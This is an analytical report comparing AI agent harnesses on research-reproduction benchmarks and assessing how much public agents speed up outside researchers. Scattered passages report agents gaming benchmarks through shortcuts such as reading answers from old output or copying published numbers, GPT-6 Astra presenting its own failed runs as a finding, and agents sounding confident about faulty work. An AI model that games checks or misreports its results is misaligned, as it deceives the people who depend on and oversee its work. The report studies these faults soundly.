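| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Up to Opus 4.1, the specialised harness, CORE-Agent, produced the best score. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and solved 35 of 45 tasks, while CORE-Agent had solved 19 with the same model. The leaderboard's team confirmed the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The Claude Code run was also cheaper, at $87 compared with $169 for CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. These figures don't count savings from reused computation.

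The fair comparison is between Claude Code's 78% and CORE-Agent's 42%, which is one of the largest gaps in any harness comparison. Some accounts of this result give Claude Code 95%, but that score includes corrections for which the team gave no CORE-Agent equivalent. The team made them after finding that its grading was too strict on eight tasks and that a ninth was impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

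The team offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, which would be a real advantage for a native harness. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. In that case, Claude Code's lead would mostly show that CORE-Agent was out of date.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs and found 15 hard tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from old output. They fixed or removed these tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. The native harness in the table below is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

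| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Native harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 fell from 36 points to 8 points, which is three tasks. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent solved every task and Claude Code missed three. If CORE-Agent's instructions were holding back strong models, or if newer Claude models needed Claude Code, Claude Code should have done better than CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6. The change of tasks presumably explains part of the difference, so much of the original 36-point gap may have come from faults in the benchmark that affected one harness more than the other.

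GPT-5.4, by contrast, solved 17 more tasks in Codex than in CORE-Agent. If the variance in this table's scores is split as before, the model accounts for about 20%, the type of harness for 21% and the interaction between them for 59%. The split is rough because reasoning settings varied. The Claude models reasoned before answering in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent, and GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Still, the best harness for this work clearly depends on the model.

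### Why the same harness suits one model and not another

In one reproduction task, GPT-5.4 failed because of a fault in the CORE-Agent harness, but Opus 4.6 passed. The harness's set-up contained broken links to the data, so the input folder looked empty. Opus 4.6 replaced the links with correct ones. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

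The harness also influenced how models looked for answers. GPT-5.4 used an image tool to read results off a figure in 1% of runs in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. When the agent read a figure after the paper's code had run cleanly, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 47% when it had abandoned the original code and fell back on a figure. Nadgir and colleagues attribute much of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these fallbacks.

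Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the paper's code from scratch. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where both happened, which suggests that it isn't just a result of harder tasks pushing agents into rewriting. Codex's agents used a direct fix 82% of the time and CORE-Agent's 49%. A user could encourage direct fixes with a line or two of instructions, though nobody has measured how much this would help.

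Adding subagents made no visible difference. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex without them and between 92.3% and 97.4% when allowed up to one, three, six or nine subagents at once, with no consistent trend as the limit rose.

Running two harnesses might help more. Opus 4.5 had the same score in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For each task, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at least one of the three harnesses, and so did GPT-5.4. Nobody could have picked the right harness for each task in advance, but a researcher who runs the same reproduction in two public harnesses can treat a disagreement as a warning that at least one answer is wrong.

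### Rebuilding a paper without its code

*PaperBench* (2025) sets a harder task. The agent gets a machine-learning paper but not the authors' code, and has to write the software, run the experiments and match the results. The benchmark covers 20 papers, which its creators and the papers' authors broke down into 8,316 small requirements. A language model grades the agent's work on each requirement.

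The first harness, BasicAgent, let models stop at any time. Most stopped early, either because they treated the task as finished or because they hit a problem they couldn't solve. The second harness, IterativeAgent, therefore removed the option to stop and prompted models to work in small steps.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
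| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The change nearly doubled the score of OpenAI's o1 and lowered Claude's by about a quarter. Claude had less to gain because it was the only model that hadn't often stopped early, and the new prompts apparently suited it less. The team suspected that Claude might have stayed ahead of o1 if they had removed the option to stop without changing the prompts. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that fixing a fault seen in most models can make a harness worse for a model that doesn't have it.

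Forcing an agent to keep working also had limits. o1 scored only 26.0% when given 36 hours instead of 12. On a smaller set of papers, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour, and people with machine-learning training overtook it after about a day.

In more recent tests, the best harness still changes from paper to paper. *SA-Bench* (2026) compared BasicAgent with OpenHands and with PaperCoder, a harness designed to turn papers into code. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, out of 1, on four of the benchmark's papers.

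| Paper | BasicAgent | PaperCoder | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| score | 0.272 | 0.342 | 0.281 |
| uno | 0.120 | 0.226 | 0.239 |
| voting-lb | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.359 |
| wdno | 0.204 | 0.295 | 0.291 |

PaperCoder and OpenHands each did best on two papers, but PaperCoder took about three to five times as long. On the paper "score", switching from BasicAgent to PaperCoder raised Claude's result by 0.07 and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 0.10. A specialised harness may therefore be worth trying on a particular paper, but a general one did about as well here in much less time.

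*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce papers from many scientific fields. GPT-6 Astra in Codex earned 59% of the available credit and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code earned 58%. But Astra passed the benchmark's 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. Each model ran in a single harness, so these scores can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. They leave plenty of room for improvement, unlike scores on CORE-Bench, which are already so close to 100% that a better harness could add very little.

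### When a better prompt isn't enough

A model trained for research might have skills that no harness can supply. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a model trained to replicate papers. Faraday beat both Claude and Codex on 73% of tasks similar to its training tasks, and on 60% of tasks from research areas it had never trained on.

The team then tried to close the gap by improving Codex's prompt. In each of 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read the earlier attempts and the judge's comments and rewrote the prompt. Codex with the final prompt still scored below Faraday.

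This matters for internal research agents because developers can train their models on their own research tasks. If that training gives a model better habits for vague, long-running work, an outsider with only an older public model couldn't fully make up for it with instructions. However, the experiment changed only the prompt and didn't give Codex new tools, better feedback or a separate agent to check its work. In the tuning experiment by Lin and colleagues, new tools helped but a new prompt alone didn't.

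### Contests and open-ended science

MLE-bench covers the more routine side of machine learning, using past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. In 2024, GPT-4o won medals more often in AIDE, a harness designed for such contests, than in OpenHands. AIDE writes many candidate programs, scores them and keeps improving the best. Meta's AIRA agents later raised the scores with a similar search and better instructions for writing and repairing the programs.

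These results fit the early ones from CORE-Bench, where, with a fairly weak model, a specialised harness beat a general one. They are a poor guide to whether an internal research harness would help now. *PaperBench* notes that many Kaggle competitions are dated and fairly simple. A competition also gives the agent a clear score to improve, which much of research lacks.

*ASI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, has more recent comparisons, and in two of them the model did clearly worse in its developer's own harness than in Claude Code. MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 16.2 in Xiaomi's MiMo Code and 23.3 in Claude Code. Kimi K2.7 scored 19.7 in Moonshot AI's Kimi Code and 27.3 in Claude Code. Kimi K3, a newer model, scored about the same in both. For at least the two older models, outsiders could get better results by using Claude Code instead of the developer's harness.

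### AlphaEvolve and its open copies

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is one of the few internal research systems with public imitations. It uses Gemini models to change a program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Google DeepMind as saying that AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

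OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are open-source projects that use the same general method as AlphaEvolve. Using publicly available models from several companies, both have reported about the same result as AlphaEvolve on one of its demonstration problems, fitting circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. On that problem, at least, neither the hidden parts of AlphaEvolve's harness nor Google's choice of models was essential.

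Circle packing is an easy test for a copy of AlphaEvolve, though, because anyone can check a solution in moments and the whole problem fits in a short program. Outsiders can't try to repeat the Gemini result because they would need Google's code and hardware. Nobody has run AlphaEvolve and its copies with the same model and budget on a broad set of problems, so the harnesses could still perform differently on harder ones.

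Public tools of this kind also haven't visibly sped up optimisation in general. METR collected records for seven long-running problems, such as training a small model quickly, compressing text and improving a chess engine, and none showed a clear acceleration. A system from the company Hiverge did cut the 2.59-second record for training a well-known image classifier by about 23%. Five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun were credited to AI, but they made up a fairly small share of its overall progress.

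METR thinks it is quite plausible that AI companies are finding more improvements and keeping them private. OpenAI, for example, has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that improved the efficiency of the company's text generation by more than 15%. Better internal harnesses could explain this, but so could a developer's other advantages or its having more valuable systems to improve.

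Outsiders may also be held back by restrictions on the model itself. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, quoted by METR, the company limits the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building systems for pretraining. Anthropic at first did this without notifying users, but later made it explicit. An outsider could copy an internal harness exactly and still get worse results on such work. Researchers who test a harness with Fable 5 without accounting for these limits could also wrongly attribute poor results to the harness.

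### Epoch AI's own research work

Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Benchmarks, by contrast, mostly use tasks that a program can grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average.

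Hong (2026) updated the test in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

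The test didn't vary the harness to see which of these faults would go away, but other experiments give some idea.

A harness could probably catch some of the mistakes agents make when running experiments. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for a pilot study so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Software can easily count empty or cut-off answers and warn the agent before it writes up the results. Someone has to think of each check in advance, but a research group can add one whenever it finds a new mistake. A developer with thousands of logged research sessions would find more of these mistakes, so an internal harness could have an advantage over public scaffolds.

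Agents' reliance on their first attempts is harder to fix. A harness can make an agent try several approaches, which should help when there is a reliable score for choosing between them, such as training speed or accuracy on new data. Without one, the agent has to judge its own attempts, and Hong found that models favour their own work even when a person's is better. Making agents keep working also had mixed results in *PaperBench*. It raised two models' scores but lowered Claude's, and o1 gained little from another 24 hours.

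The reuse of ideas is the problem a harness seems least likely to fix. A harness could search the literature and reject already published proposals, but the model would still have to think of a better one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this more directly by asking agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, which the models had never seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time.

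More agents may not help much with ideas either. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. In the first group, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. This is good evidence that a shared system with open data and code can help agents find errors, but it gives less reason to expect that a company could get original research just by connecting more agents.

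Poor judgement about what matters falls somewhere in between. Clear instructions and good examples should help, but they weren't enough when Epoch AI asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic. Despite having many examples of the organisation's style, the model produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. On the easier task of making a basic chart, Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable result on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work.

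## What do researchers outside the labs gain from public agents?

Benchmarks test agents on prepared tasks, but researchers have to choose their own tasks, check the results and pay for the tokens. The same public harness could therefore help one group much more than another. Studies of people at work suggest that researchers outside the labs gain from public agents, mostly through faster coding, but that much of the gain disappears before the research is finished.

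### The same product inside and outside OpenAI

Codex offers the closest comparison because both outsiders and OpenAI's staff use it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with personal accounts, users at outside organisations, and OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI employed or paid all the paper's authors. The figures below are for June 2026, and the last two rows cover only people who used Codex that week.

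| | Personal accounts | Outside organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens (the rest is ChatGPT) | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Ran two or more agents at once | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Used a skill (shared, reusable instructions) | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week, while most outside users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, agents ran for a total of about 71 hours a day, far more than is typical outside the company.

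Task length is harder to compare, because Johnston and colleagues estimated it only for personal accounts. A classifier judged how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who made at least one request judged to take over an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For requests judged to take more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These figures cover what people asked for, whether or not Codex completed it.

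In the second half of 2025, OpenAI's staff used Codex much as outside organisations do now, with engineers relying on it and other departments lagging behind. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, then reached 75% within a month. OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, so encouragement and practice probably mattered, although the product was also improving.

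Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on the model's abilities, people would use agents in similar ways wherever the same model was available. The large differences therefore suggest that the surroundings matter. But several things besides the surroundings also differ between the groups:

- OpenAI's staff can use models that customers don't have yet.
- Staff have no limit on how much they use, while customers pay for a plan or hit a cap.
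- Staff work at an AI company and know its models well, while many personal users are students or hobbyists.
- Staff can connect Codex to internal data and to colleagues' instructions.
- Outsiders may do much of their agent work in Claude Code or another rival product, which these figures leave out.

The paper also measures how much researchers use agents, not what they accomplish with them. A researcher with five agents running may be getting five times as much done, or may just be repeating an unnecessary experiment in five versions.

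### A randomised trial with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial, which gives better evidence about results. The trial began in March 2026, when a team recruited quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. MIT had advertised it to researchers from third-year doctoral students to full professors.

Of the 1,208 people who qualified, 248 already used coding agents, and the team followed them separately. Of the other 960, 400 received two months of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code and was worth about $200 in total, and 560 formed the control group (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*). The team surveyed everyone at the start, after three months and after six months, and about 80% of both groups answered the last survey.

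A Korean news report, 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, adds that the team assigned whole departments to one group or the other, which should have made it harder for the control group to pick up the tool from colleagues. MIT Sloan paid for the study, and Anthropic supplied the accounts and tokens for the analysis. One of the three authors works at Anthropic, and another took a paid position there during the study.

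The table compares the control group with a group randomly assigned to receive Claude Code and a group that had already chosen to use coding agents.

| Difference from the control group | Given Claude Code | Already using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers submitted or posted | +3.5% (95% interval −6.4% to +14.5%) | +27% |
| Quality of papers, graded by Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.02 standard deviations | +0.28 standard deviations |

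Researchers who got Claude Code started 14% more projects but didn't produce significantly more papers, or better ones. Six months is short for academic publishing, so some of the extra projects may still become papers. The confidence interval for papers also includes a 14% rise. The researchers reported both counts themselves.

The early adopters did much better on every measure, but they had chosen the tool themselves and, as the team suspects, may have been more productive to begin with. An earlier survey from the same project, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), found that users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The trial found a far smaller effect than that gap would suggest if the tool had caused it.

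Uptake was modest. Song reports that after six months, 46% of the people given Claude Code regularly used a coding agent, compared with 27% of the control group. Once the free period ended, 31% of the first group and 14% of the control group paid for Claude Max. The 14% gain in projects is therefore an average that includes many people who had stopped using the tool or barely started, and the control group was adopting similar tools. The effect of using an agent is probably larger.

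The researchers' other constraints help explain why more projects didn't lead to more papers. Among those who didn't use coding agents, 56% said that getting data held them back at least moderately, and 49% said the same of writing. Only 34% said so of data cleaning and coding, where Claude Code helped most. In the group that received Claude Code, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, but just 6% said they had more time to think or write.

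The harness may have contributed to this pattern. The team suspects that people using a command-line tool tend to ask for code, and that few would think to ask it to find a dataset or draft a discussion section. The trial didn't test this. In an unplanned analysis, people who spent more time coding than writing before the trial produced 23.6% more papers if they were given Claude Code. If that result holds up, AI researchers, who often write a lot of code, could gain more than the average social scientist did.

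### Checking takes the time that coding saves

Software companies have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the gain didn't fully carry over to software output, because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

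Scientists who write software describe much the same thing. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) collects accounts of eight projects, mostly in the life sciences, from teams that used Codex, three of which also used Claude Code. The teams said that agents greatly sped up development and let small groups take on work they couldn't otherwise have done. The agents produced first versions quickly, but resolving unusual cases and small numerical differences took much longer, and the agents often sounded confident when their work contained clear errors. The most reliable checks compared the output with an existing tool or a known answer. OpenAI chose which projects to publish, so the accounts are better evidence of how the work changes than of how much a typical scientist gains.

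Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes an example from outside software, in which a researcher named Hall had an agent update an old paper. The agent gathered new data, ran the analyses, made the figures and drafted a new version with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to check the work by hand. The agent had missed some of the data and coded some of it wrongly, and Hall concluded that it needed close supervision by someone with doctoral-level training.

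Agents can also do some of the checking. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an open-source workflow that was run on the data and code behind 4,452 published economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496, and developed a new extension of the analysis in 923. People would still need to check the flagged discrepancies, which would take a long time, but few research groups could have attempted a project of this size by hand. Of the three researchers, one worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

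### Gains in value and gains in speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how AI changed the value of their work, the median estimates were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

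METR's explanation is that people take on more "Cadillac tasks" once AI makes them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project.

These estimates could easily be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

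Even so, the answers can be roughly compared with those from people inside the companies. The median answer in OpenAI's staff survey implied a gain of about 1.7 times, which is within METR's range for value. For Anthropic, METR inferred from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. The self-reports don't show a clear gap between insiders and outsiders, but there could still be one, since the questions differed and OpenAI published its survey more than six months after METR's respondents answered theirs.

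METR's caution about self-reports comes partly from its own trial in early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. The tools in that trial are long out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

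METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. A growing number of developers refused to take part because the study required them to do some tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

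### Where public discoveries have sped up

Public records of discoveries might show whether outsiders are gaining a lot from agents. In August 2026, METR looked for changes in the pace of discovery in several fields and found the sharpest one in software vulnerabilities. Disclosures in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. In the encryption library OpenSSL, they rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Most of the credits for AI-found vulnerabilities in cURL name people at AI security companies, so much of this gain seems to come from specialists outside the main AI developers. Known cases of attackers exploiting a vulnerability have increased much more slowly than disclosures, and severe vulnerabilities have increased more slowly than minor ones.

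Mathematics has probably sped up as well, although METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. METR also found three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI during the year. Liam Price solved one of them using GPT-5.4 Pro, which was available to paying customers.

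By contrast, METR's seven optimisation records, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, are closer to everyday AI research and showed no clear acceleration. Besides secrecy at the companies, METR suggests the difference may arise because people spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, or because models are better at some kinds of discovery. Ease of checking can't fully explain it, since a faster training script is about as easy to check as a security flaw.

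### Safety researchers outside the companies

METR is a safety organisation outside the AI companies, and its staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR leans slightly towards thinking its staff answered more accurately, because they know how badly people overestimated the benefit in its first trial. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit agents less well.

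METR (2026) also estimated time savings from a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. This method probably overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the tasks that staff did without AI, and because people tend to do work they specialise in, so staff working without AI would have been faster than the engineer in the estimate. The model's estimates had also been tested against only 34 known times.

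These seven people used a public harness for their own work. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and CAIS have often used generic harnesses to test models, sometimes with large token budgets. But those budgets are a poor guide to what a safety researcher can spend on agents each day, especially at a university or a small nonprofit.

This evidence is thin and comes from a few well-connected organisations that specialise in evaluating models. It can't show what independent researchers spend or gain, or whether agents help as much with interpretability or theory as with building evaluations. The social-science results suggest that safety researchers who mostly write code would gain more than those who mostly think and write, but this is a guess based on a different field.

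### What could explain a gap between insiders and outsiders?

OpenAI's staff clearly use agents more than outsiders do. It is less certain that they also get more research done per hour of their own time, and several explanations are possible.

All three groups in the Codex study used Codex, so a better harness is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference in use. The surrounding instructions and connections do differ, as the figures for skills show. An outside group can write its own skills, but that takes time, and it can't copy OpenAI's knowledge of its own systems.

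Newer models could speed up research a lot. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, the pilot avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. It covered only one task, chosen to be easy to score, so the benefit on vaguer work could be smaller. But if lab staff always have a model a few months ahead of the public's, they would keep an advantage of this kind even as public models improve.

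Spending differs even more. The social scientists received a subscription worth about $200 for two months, while the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model output a day by mid-August. The gap in tokens is smaller than the gap in dollars, because a subscription can allow more use than the same money would buy at list prices. Spending also depends partly on usefulness, since people who get more out of agents have more reason to run them.

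Skill probably matters too. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people who knew more about a task's subject succeeded more often. A researcher at an AI company who directs an agent through a training run knows the subject and has colleagues to ask. The rapid change in OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams suggests that people can learn to use agents quickly when their employer makes it a priority. The social scientists got a tutorial, but most had no such support at work.

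Some of the best evidence suggests that how much an agent speeds up research depends on the type of work. Claude Code helped social scientists with coding, but data and writing still delayed their papers. At an AI company, more of the work is code, the data are often already on the cluster, and a researcher doesn't need a journal's approval to use a result. The same agent in the same harness could therefore speed up a team at OpenAI much more than a sociology department.

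Part of the apparent gap may also come from differences between the people being compared. In the social-science study, early adopters produced 27% more papers than the control group, while randomly chosen users produced only 3.5% more. AI companies hire people who are keen on AI and good at programming, so comparing their staff with average users doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. A trial could remove some of this confusion by giving one group of outside AI researchers public agents with a budget like OpenAI's, and giving a similar group an ordinary subscription. If the first group did far better, money would explain more of the gap than a private harness does.
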